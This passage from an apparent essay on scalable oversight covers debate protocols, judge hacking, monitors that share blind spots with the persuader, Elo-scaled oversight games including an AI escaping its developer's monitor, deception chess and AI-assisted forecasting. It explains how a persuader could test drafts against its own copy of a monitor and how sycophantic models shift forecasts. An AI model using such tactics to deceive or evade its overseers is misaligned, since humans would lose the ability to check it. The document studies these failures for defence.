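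In the argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden error, the estimator can give each step a 99.9 percent chance of being true. If these chances are independent, the argument has a 37 percent chance of being sound (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the error is cannot show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average with about as much computing power as the prover has.

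The same tactic can defeat an honest prover. If all 1,000 steps are true, the prover can show that one deserves 100 percent instead of 99.9, but so small a correction hardly counts against the estimator. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. A programmer might provide many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them matters little. If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when their conclusions are true. It errs on the side of false alarms. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.)

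The protocol's practical value depends on how many important decisions have stable arguments behind them, which the mathematics can't settle. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. Several independent reasons might favour hiring Okafor over Lind, but a claim that a complex AI system is safe to release may depend on hundreds of steps that all have to hold.

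A newer protocol, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), also removes the need for the opponent to know which steps are wrong. The opponent only has to understand the argument well enough to pick out steps on which the conclusion depends heavily. The paper proves a limit on which problems this family of protocols can settle efficiently when the human judge can only answer questions.

### Judges' systematic errors

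These protocols end with a person answering a small question, and they rely on her answer being right. If her mistakes are random, asking several times or asking several people will help. If they follow a pattern, a debater can learn the pattern and exploit it, which researchers call judge hacking. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge. It also pointed out that bribes and threats can work even if the debater cannot carry them out, as long as the judge believes them. In an experiment by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, rhetorical tricks shifted human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average.

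A low overall error rate gives a judge little protection. She might be wrong on only 1 percent of the questions that people normally ask her, but if a debater can steer every debate towards a question in that 1 percent, she could be wrong nearly every time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests a partial defence, which lets the AI arguing against a claim replace the judge's answers on a small, fixed share of questions. In theory, a claim then wins only if the argument for it would survive errors on any set of questions that size.

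It is hard to decide which questions to measure the share against. If the share is 1 percent of ordinary questions, trained debaters may ask strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1 percent. It is also hard to know how often judges err on questions whose answers nobody can check. The institute suggests that larger teams of experts with more time could give some idea of the error rate, at least where extra effort produces better answers.

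Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) have proposed juries as a remedy. The idea goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each juror is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time and a majority of seven about 97 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* stresses that such results hold only in suitable circumstances.

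A debater who chooses the question can avoid those circumstances. If a common bias makes each juror wrong 80 percent of the time on a question, then by the same arithmetic a jury of seven is wrong 97 percent of the time. A jury helps if its members have different weaknesses, so that no single question misleads most of them, but adding more people with the same weakness makes the result worse.

Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of AI judges, about half of which they had primed with a false belief. When seven judges based on different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent. The accuracy of panels consisting only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 51 to 48 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference. The diverse judges also had different personas, so the benefit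 may not have come from the mix of models alone.

### Blind spots shared by the tool and the persuader

An overseer's protective tool often resembles the persuader. Both may be language models trained on similar data, or even the same model. Suppose an adviser and a tool are each wrong on 10 percent of questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 percent of questions. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong on at least 5 percent, and on those questions the tool will confirm the adviser's mistake.

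Tests of AI judges suggest that shared errors are common. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible three-judge panel drawn from five AI judges. The best panel was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge. On 83 items where that judge was confidently wrong, the combined verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer 82 times. Some of these may be errors in the answer key, since we would also expect such strong agreement if the judges were right. The results of *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) are a little more encouraging, because panels were less sensitive than single judges to superficial features such as an apology in the text, although even the best panel was still affected.

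A persuader can also exploit a blind spot deliberately. A persuader with its own copy of a tool that catches 90 percent of misleading messages can write 12 drafts, test them all and send one that passes. If each draft independently has a 10 percent chance of passing, at least one will pass 72 percent of the time. A persuader built on the same model as the tool might not need to test its drafts, because an argument it rates as convincing is likely to pass the tool too.

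An older model may share fewer of the persuader's errors, but it is also weaker. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that AI judges looking for illegitimate shortcuts in solutions to science problems tended to miss them when a problem was beyond the judges' own ability. A company therefore has to accept a weaker judge to get a more independent one, unless it can find an equally capable model with a different history, such as one from another developer.

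The tool, like a human auditor, also needs evidence that doesn't come from the persuader, which UK AISI lists as a separate research problem. Two quite different models may well make the same mistake about Okafor's career if they read the same one-sided summary of it.

### What happens as the capability gap widens

Engels and colleagues tried to put numbers on how oversight fails. They used the Elo scale from chess, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. They call the overseer the Guard and the AI that tries to escape oversight Houdini. If their ratings at a particular oversight game are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability:

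1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50 percent chance, and a Houdini that is 400 points ahead cuts it to about 9 percent.

These game ratings depend on a model's general capability, measured by votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Below some level of general capability, a model can't play the game, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its game rating rises linearly with general capability until it plays as well as the game allows, then levels off. The lower threshold fits Irving and Askell's argument that debate needs a judge of some minimum ability.

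AI models played both sides in four games. The success rates below are for a Houdini 400 points ahead of the initial Guard in general capability.

| Game | What Houdini does | What the Guard does | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them | Works out who the hidden player is | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer against another debater | Picks the correct answer | 51.7% |
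| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests | Inspects the code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI that tries to escape from its developer | Plays the developer's monitor | 9.4% |

Debate's higher figure is less of an exception than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The other figures are low even though they assume the most favourable use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time give only a 66 percent chance of overall success.

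The trends are more encouraging than the success rates. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra capability helped the Guard more than it helped Houdini, and in Debate and Wargames, stronger Houdinis did hardly better than weak ones. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often, mainly because more of their hidden faults worked. Guards were no worse at spotting the faults that worked.

If those trends continued, a Guard that stayed a fixed distance behind Houdini in these three games would do better as both improved, but one that stopped improving would do worse as Houdini improved. By this reasoning, an assisted overseer's prospects depend heavily on how often someone upgrades her tools.

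If one failure means a permanent loss of control and each round has a 1 percent chance of failure, the chance of still being in control falls to half after 69 rounds.

These estimates are rough guides at best. No human played the Guard, and the Houdinis were instructed to deceive, whereas a model that became deceptive through training might be much better at it. The ratings also don't account for blind spots that a tool shares with the persuader. Two tools with the same rating get the same predicted chance of success, even if one is a copy of the persuader and the other has entirely different weaknesses.

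## What computer-assisted chess shows about adding a human to a stronger machine

No person took part in Engels and colleagues' games, but chess players have worked with machines stronger than themselves for about twenty years, and every game has a result. These machines are chess engines, programs that evaluate positions and propose moves. A centaur is a person who consults engines during a game. If centaurs beat engines that play alone, the combination has synergy. A centaur has an easier job than an overseer who faces a persuader, because engines don't try to persuade anyone.

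### Kasparov's experiment and the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In June 1998, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each player had a PC running chess software and an hour per game. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The León match ended 3–3, which he attributes to the machines cancelling out his advantage in calculation. Because both players had computers, the match couldn't show whether either of them played better than the software would have alone.

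Online freestyle chess tournaments let engines playing alone compete against humans working with engines. Participants could use any help, including computers, databases and grandmasters. In the main stage of the 2005 event, 43 entrants had an hour each per game plus 15 seconds per move. The favourite was Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), a 16-processor Hydra playing unattended scored 3.5 points out of 8. A 32-processor version with some human intervention scored 4, though its team had installed it only two days before the event.

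ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Only one was an engine playing without a human, and it lost heavily to a grandmaster with a weaker machine.

The remaining quarter-finalist, an unknown entry called ZackS, won the tournament. In the final it won 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who worked with another strong player and computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen about 1400, and some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points higher. Under the Elo formula, a player facing that gap without computers could expect to score about 0.3 percent of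 the points.

### What the humans contributed

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. They split the moves between them and explored each in depth, then compared the evaluations of different engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They knew how each engine tended to evaluate particular kinds of position. They also looked for consequences that lay just beyond the point where an engine stopped calculating.

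They sometimes overruled the engines. In a game they won against Dobrov, nearly all their engines preferred a quiet pawn move. They moved their queen instead, to force Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could carry out his only sensible plan.

Kasparov concluded from the tournament that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and even to "a strong human + machine + inferior process". "Weak" is a little misleading, because although Cramton and Stephen were weak at chess, Stephen had already run more than 10,000 engine games on the tournament's server. Six of the eight quarter-finalists held chess titles, which suggests that chess strength still helped. One tournament victory is also weak evidence for a general rule. Two years later, an entry under the name ZackS finished 54th out of 112 in another freestyle event.

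Humans also did better when they had more time. In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move. Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster, won two games and drew the third in a correspondence match against Hydra in 2005 that lasted many months. His best rating in ordinary chess was 2128, far below grandmaster level.

A game played by Jon Edwards, who later became world correspondence champion, shows what a person could do with that time. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how he reached a position in which a published opening guide recommended castling. The engines of the day also recommended it, because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn. But the pawn was worthless, since the opponent could set up an unbreakable blockade. Edwards instead played a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. The engines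 couldn't calculate far enough ahead to distinguish the two endgames.

### Freestyle chess as the engines improved

Teams of humans and engines did not stay ahead of unattended engines for long. Four engines playing alone reached the final of the second freestyle event in 2006. The engine Rybka, running unattended on 32 processors, came first in the main stage of the sixth event in June 2007, with 6.5 points out of 8. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, counted five unattended engines among the ten qualifiers for the final. No grandmaster qualified. A human playing with an engine did win that final, but he was Vasik Rajlich, who had written Rybka.

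*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the quality of moves in 850 performances at freestyle events between 2005 and 2008 with that in 849 performances by engines in other competitions, using a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate the moves. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they played the move it rated best, but their average error was slightly larger than that of the competing engines. The comparison may understate what the humans added, because many of those engines had more time per move and many of the freestyle entrants were unattended engines.

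By 2014, centaurs (humans playing with engine assistance) had a small lead over unattended engines. That year, thirty invited participants played a 29-round tournament called the Freestyle Battle, with 90 minutes each per game plus 15 seconds per move. In the 96 games between centaurs and unattended engines over the first 18 rounds, the centaurs won 24, lost 13 and drew 59, which gave them 56 percent of the points (Nickel, 2014, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*). If the games are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just under 50 percent to 62 percent, so the lead could conceivably be due to luck.

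The centaurs also had White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 percent with White and 44 percent with Black, so they would have scored about 54 percent if they had played each colour equally often. Thirty of the games were against Cryptic, a privately developed engine that ran on some of the best hardware in the tournament. The centaurs won four of those games, lost four and drew 22, so their whole lead came from the other 66.

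Nickel's list of what people could still contribute resembles the ZackS method. They could decide how long to think and which lines to analyse more deeply, compare engines, choose between moves the engines rated equally, and apply their knowledge of how certain structures play out. But they also used up the team's time. An unattended engine keeps calculating while its opponent thinks, and nobody has to read a screen or enter its moves by hand. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists games in the same tournament that were decided by a wrongly entered move, and one that a player under time pressure resigned in an only slightly worse position.

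In another game, Erdogan Günes didn't play a winning queen check because several of his engines rated the position as a draw. Nickel thinks Günes trusted them too much. When Nickel tested the position afterwards, Houdini, one of the favourite engines of the time, took 80 minutes to rate the check even slightly above other moves. Rybka, by then out of fashion, found the winning idea in five minutes. Several tools shared a blind spot here, and an older tool with a different history would have helped.

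A centaur team called Intagrand won the 2014 Freestyle Battle with 20.5 points out of 29, one point ahead of the field (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). In a 2017 freestyle tournament with a $20,000 prize fund, an engine finished first and the best centaur third.

### Correspondence chess and the rise of the draw

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines. In the final of the 32nd world championship, players had 50 days for every ten moves, so a person had plenty of time to direct the analysis. The figures in the table come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, except those for the latest final, which come from an ICCF official's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025).

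| World championship final | Years | Games drawn | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 22 of 85 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 52 of 120 | 43.3% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 43 of 120 | 35.8% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 71 of 105 | 67.6% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 90 of 120 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 127 of 136 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 119 of 136 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 of 136 | 92.6% |

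Even these figures overstate how often one player outplays another. All ten wins in the 33rd final resulted from the death of a former champion during the event. Ten other players, who had drawn all their remaining games, shared the title. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 games, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Of the 120 games that didn't involve that player, 116 were draws.

Edwards won the 32nd final on a tie-break, with 2 wins and 14 draws. One of the two wins resulted from a clerical error.

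### Useless humans or drawn games

One explanation for the draws is that the human no longer adds anything, so two centaurs are effectively two equally good engines. In that case, overseers should expect to become useless too as AI systems outgrow them. Another explanation is that the human still helps but rarely changes the result, because well-played chess ends in a draw whoever finds the moves. A person might then still add something in fields where AI systems make more mistakes.

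The freestyle results support the view that humans became useless, because centaurs in those events faced engines playing alone. Centaurs had a clear advantage in 2005, a small one in 2014 and none at the top of the table in 2017. The override formula roughly predicts this decline, since a better engine leaves fewer errors to correct while a wrongly entered move does as much damage as before. Edwards's account also supports the view. He used to win by out-researching his opponents, and he writes that the arrival of strong neural-network engines changed everything.

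But Edwards doesn't think the human has become irrelevant. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he denies that the best computers simply prevailed in the 32nd final. He describes his new opening ideas and long manoeuvres as "human inspired and directed", with computers checking them. A champion has an obvious interest in saying so, but one of his draws shows how a human contribution might not show up in the results. Edwards had a four-step plan for forcing an opponent's pawn down the board. The first two steps worked, and he believed he could force the third, but he estimated that it would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, at which point the rules treat a game as drawn. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw.

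The draw rate in correspondence chess can't show whether humans add anything to their engines. Every player in a world championship final is a centaur, a human working with an engine, so we would expect nearly all draws whether the humans were equally useful or equally useless. Draws also hide real differences in skill. Suppose a centaur makes a losing mistake in 2 percent of games and an unattended engine does so in 4 percent. The centaur would score only 51 percent against the engine. Distinguishing that from an even match with reasonable confidence would take about 570 games, and a world championship final has 136.

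A fairer test would start games from unbalanced positions, in which one side is close to winning and small mistakes matter. Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* discusses an ICCF tournament that imposes such openings, but it would still match centaurs against other centaurs. Measuring what the human adds would require a centaur to play an unattended engine on identical hardware, with each taking both sides of every position.

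People clearly improved engine play for about a decade, but this ended because engines got better at the things people had been doing for them. People now probably add almost nothing in games lasting a few hours. It is less clear whether an expert with days per move still adds something.

### Deception chess

In all these games, the engines were on the human's side. Starting in 2023, a few volunteers ran a different experiment called deception chess. They intended it as a small model of people who rely on advice about AI safety from AI systems that might be lying.

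A weak player faces a computer opponent that would normally win. Three stronger players advise the player in a text chat. One wants the player to win, and the other two secretly want the player to lose. All three can give reasons for their suggestions, and the player chooses every move. The organiser thought the advisers shouldn't use engines, because then even they wouldn't understand why a move was good.

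In the first game, the player's rating was roughly 800 to 900, the advisers' about 1500 to 1600 and the computer's perhaps 1200 to 1300. The player won after two and a half hours. The liars spent the first half of the game mostly recommending good moves to earn trust. One of them later proposed a pointless king move, which everyone else rejected. He kept recommending it, because an honest adviser wouldn't have given in to people he believed were lying.

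The player had not worked out whom to trust, and near the end he put a 70 percent chance on one of the liars being the honest adviser. At one point the honest adviser recommended a queen move that would have been a mistake, and a liar talked the player out of it, partly by suggesting it was a plot. Later the honest adviser recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame. The player refused because the sacrifice looked suspicious, but he was far enough ahead to win anyway.

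In the second game, by contrast, the player lost. The player was new to chess and sometimes misread the notation. The advisers all had online ratings of about 1900, and the computer's was nominally 1400. Late in the game, one of the liars suggested capturing a rook in the corner. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder because it left the player's queen open to capture. With time running short, the player took the rook.

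Afterwards the player said he was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying. He had misunderstood the rules and thought there was only one liar, but when he learned there were two, he correctly named the other with 90 percent confidence. The first player won while favouring a liar, and the second lost by following the advice of someone he had identified as a liar. A tool that helps people spot deceivers may therefore not help them make good decisions, and vice versa.

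These games are closer to persuasion than centaur play is, because the lying advisers chose which bad moves to recommend and when. An engine makes mistakes where its calculations fail, but a liar can save a bad move for when the player is hurried or has come to trust him, and can give a plausible reason for it. The liars could also attack the honest adviser's credibility, which engines don't do to each other.

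The second game also suggests how a wider skill gap can favour the liars. The advisers could discuss little with the beginner beyond the next move or two, so they had to argue from general principles, such as whether an attack looked promising. The honest adviser found it harder to show that his principles applied. The beginner, who was the judge in this debate, could no longer follow the argument to the details that would have settled it.

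The organiser ran only these two games, so they illustrate what can happen but can't establish how often advice like this succeeds. The games differed in the player's experience and the opponent as well as the skill gap. One proposed extension would have language models play all five roles, with access to engines of various strengths. Another would replace the human advisers with an AI much stronger than both players. The AI would advise one player, who wouldn't know whether it had been built to help them win or make them lose. With either design, researchers could run many games and vary the skill gap systematically.

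### How far the analogy goes

Advice is easier to judge in chess than in most oversight work. Both players see the whole board, so an adviser can't hide evidence the way the hiring consultant did. The rules are fixed and a game ends in a clear result. Players can also often spot bad advice within a few moves and learn whom to distrust, whereas the hiring manager gets little such feedback.

An engine's evaluation is also unusually easy to check, because anyone can run a different engine on the same position for longer. Centaurs became good at this, but the mistakes they were checking for were accidental. A hostile adviser who knew which engine a player relied on could look for positions that the engine evaluated wrongly. In the position that Günes failed to win, for example, the adviser could have recommended the move that threw away the win, and a player who checked it with Houdini would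 have seen no clear problem for over an hour.

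## What AI-assisted forecasting shows

Forecasting is closer to an overseer's work than chess is. To judge whether a company will file to go public by March, a person has to decide which news to look for and which arguments to believe, and an AI adviser can leave out whatever hurts its case. But the company either files by then or doesn't, so anyone can score the forecast without judging the argument behind it.

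For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If f is the forecast probability, o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, and N is the number of questions, then:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that the company files and a 20 percent chance that a central bank cuts interest rates, and both things happen. The first forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the second (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.365. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50 percent to both questions would have scored 0.25, which is better because this forecaster was confidently wrong about the rate cut.

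### A good assistant and a bad one

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot improves people's forecasts. In November 2023, 991 online participants predicted six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the dollar's value in roubles and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best models of the time. The researchers instructed one group's chatbot to forecast like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. They instructed the other group's chatbot to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had an older, weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

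Because the answers were quantities, the researchers scored each forecast by its distance from the true value instead of using a Brier score. They scaled the distances to make them comparable across questions.

| Error (lower is better) | Weak chatbot | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
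| Group's median forecast, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group's median forecast, without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Compared with the weak chatbot, the good assistant cut individual error by 24 percent and the bad one by 28 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. One question strongly affected this result. It asked for the computing rate of the bitcoin network, an enormous number that some participants may have confused with bitcoin's price. People with the bad assistant gave much larger answers, which happened to be closer. Without that question, the reductions were 41 percent for the good assistant and 29 percent for the bad one. This second comparison is more tentative because the researchers dropped the question only after seeing the data.

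The bad assistant helped individuals even though its own forecasts were 471 percent too high for migrants and 322 percent too high for the number of new AI papers. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that people benefited from talking through numbers and uncertainties. Many participants' guesses may also have been so poor that even a bad forecast improved them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the study does not isolate the reason. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it shows gains only relative to a weak chatbot.

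The group medians, which wild guesses barely affect, are less reassuring. Without the bitcoin question, the bad assistant nearly doubled the median's error. The assistant may have kept individuals from making wild guesses while pulling many of them in the same wrong direction. If so, having ten managers review a decision is a much weaker safeguard when all ten have consulted the same adviser.

### How AI forecasters compare with experts in 2026

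The models in that experiment were poor forecasters by current standards. Schoenegger and colleagues cite an earlier tournament in which GPT-4 did not significantly outperform a strategy that used no information.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. A system from Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which no named AI system had done before. In April, superforecasters had led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

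Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the institute has to extrapolate from them. The institute acknowledges that extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Another problem with the platform questions is that AI forecasts on them are already partly human. Many of the questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the traders' estimate of its probability. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price or crowd forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 entrants scored worse than the figure they were given and that none clearly beat it.

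The forecasting platform Metaculus offers a cleaner comparison because it hides its professional forecasters' predictions from the bots. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best-performing bots. The bot team lost by an average of 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team's deficit then fell to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

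Other contests have had similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August, including first, though de Neufville works with a company that had entered a bot. The newest results therefore show AI systems roughly level with the best human forecasters, with no clear leader yet.

Earlier claims of parity were weaker because some relied on events that had already happened. *AIA Forecaster*, a 2025 report on one AI system, made one such claim. *AI forecasting in 2026* concluded that the evidence for these claims did not rule out leaked answers or statistical noise. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) show how serious leaks can be. They repeated web searches after events had settled, using filters meant to exclude later pages, and the results all but revealed the outcome for up to 92 percent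 of questions.

### People who forecast with AI

Few overseers are professional forecasters, and AI's lead over other people is much larger. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked AI models, 346 managers and three trained investors to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They compared each predicted ranking with the final one using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guesswork. The people scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the best model scored 0.74. Combining the best person's ranking with the best model's gave 0.67, which is lower than the model's score alone.

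That combination was a calculation, and no one discussed a project with the AI. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a small pilot with live prediction-market questions. People worked in teams of three with one of four models, and then each person gave a forecast. Ming then sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Forecaster | Number | Brier score × 100 |
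|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI models alone (average) | 4 | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The average error across all 42 people with AI was about 13.6, only slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone. The nine who reasoned back and forth with the AI beat the best models, which scored 4.6, but did slightly worse than the market price. These nine were also more curious and intellectually humble than the others, so their way of working may not explain their success. The groups are tiny, and it is unclear why people who mostly adopted the AI's answers had nearly twice the AI's error when they should have scored about as well.

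The people who used AI to check a guess scored worse than 25, the score for answering 50 percent every time. Ming thinks they should have challenged their own reasoning but used the model to support it. The model may have contributed by agreeing with them. *CheatBench* (2026) tests whether a model shifts its probability towards what the user hopes or believes. In one example, the user mentions plans to invest and asks whether an AI investment bubble will burst. The researchers chose most of the questions because models' answers to them had shifted before, so the test can't measure how common such shifts are. Users would avoid the problem by asking for the AI's forecast before revealing their own.

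Ming also tried a model that withheld answers and prompted people to reason. The share of people who worked back and forth with the AI rose from 21 to 30 percent, but people disliked this model. Those who would otherwise have copied the AI's answers did no better than people without AI.

Other research gives little reason to expect large gains when people revise an AI's forecasts. Csaszar and colleagues cite experiments in which using a language model changed how broadly people thought about a strategic decision but did not necessarily improve their predictions, particularly under time pressure. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail demand in which automated forecasting did best on short-term forecasts with high uncertainty.

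### Why an average can succeed where revision fails

A person who revises an AI's forecast sees it before deciding how much to change it, whereas a statistical average combines two separate forecasts by a fixed formula, such as taking the midpoint.

Suppose an AI gives two events chances of 90 and 50 percent, a person with different information gives them 50 and 90 percent, and both events happen. The AI and the person each get a Brier score of 0.13. Averaging their forecasts gives 70 percent for both events and a better score of 0.09.

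Now suppose the person sees the AI's forecasts and, for each event, chooses between its forecast and her own. She scores 0.01 if she chooses correctly both times, 0.25 if she chooses wrongly both times, and 0.13 if she copies the AI both times. Revision can beat the average, but only if she can tell where the AI is wrong, which averaging doesn't require.

The general formula, for forecasts f and g, is:

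Midpoint's score = average of the two scores − (average of (f − g)²)/4

The midpoint of two forecasters' predictions beats the better forecaster whenever the difference between their Brier scores is less than half their average squared disagreement. Averaging in a weaker forecaster's predictions can therefore improve on a stronger forecaster's if their errors differ enough.

This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' theorem about fixed rules for combining opinions, because the theorem is about the number of right and wrong decisions, while the Brier score measures how far probabilities are from outcomes. For the four disputed job applicants in the earlier example, the midpoint of the two forecasts is 52.5 percent. Only one of the four was suitable, so the midpoint has a better Brier score than the AI's 80 percent, but a company that hired everyone above 50 percent would still hire all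 four.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined language models' forecasts with existing forecasts from markets, crowds or statistical models on 4,974 questions. The best of the four language models had a Brier score 25 percent worse than the existing forecasts, after those were corrected for past errors. Adding the language models' forecasts, with weights learned from earlier questions, still improved the existing forecasts by 3.35 percent. The improvement was larger on questions where fewer people had traded or forecast.

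When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the existing forecast first, the potential gain from combining it with the models' own forecasts fell by about half. The models probably moved towards the number they saw and so added less information. Schoenegger and others found a similar drawback in another experiment. Carro and colleagues report that showing language models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17 to 28 percent, but simply averaging the human and AI forecasts worked even better in the same experiment.

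Evidence is mixed on whether averaging AI forecasts with market prices improves accuracy. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI system was slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions, but combining the two was more accurate than the market alone. Tao and colleagues found that blending newer models' forecasts with market prices did slightly worse than using the prices alone. Their test had 144 scored questions, so a gain of 3 percent would have been easy to miss.

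Averaging forecasts helps less when the forecasters share the same errors. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that GPT-5 and people tended to err in the same direction. The correlation was very strong on ForecastBench, but the human error they report there is twice what someone would get by always answering 50 percent, so that result needs checking. On predictions for 43 social science experiments, the correlation was a modest 0.22, and adding the AI's forecasts cut the squared error by about 3 percent. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that AI models improved by reviewing one another's forecasts when the models were different but not when they were identical.

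Most of these studies added an AI to a stronger human or market forecast. Increasingly, though, the human overseer is the weaker forecaster. The formula works equally well in that case, but the Kickstarter result suggests that ordinary managers may be too far behind the AI to improve its forecasts. Carro and colleagues cite research by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and language models beat groups made up of only one or the other. The people were individually less accurate than the models, but their answers were more varied.

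The prospects are better for expert forecasters. If the Metaculus professionals and the top bots are equally accurate, the formula implies that the average of their two forecasts would be more accurate than either team's on yes-or-no questions, unless the teams always agree. Scoring that average would be a better test of whether the experts still add anything than comparing the two teams' scores.

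### Forecasts from an adviser with an agenda

No published experiment seems to have exposed human forecasters to an AI that deliberately argued for wrong forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues' bad assistant comes closest, but it was careless and did not argue for any particular conclusion. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tests the effect of misleading news, but on AI forecasters. The forecasting evidence therefore cannot show how far an AI persuader could shift a person's forecast, or whether a second AI could undo the shift.

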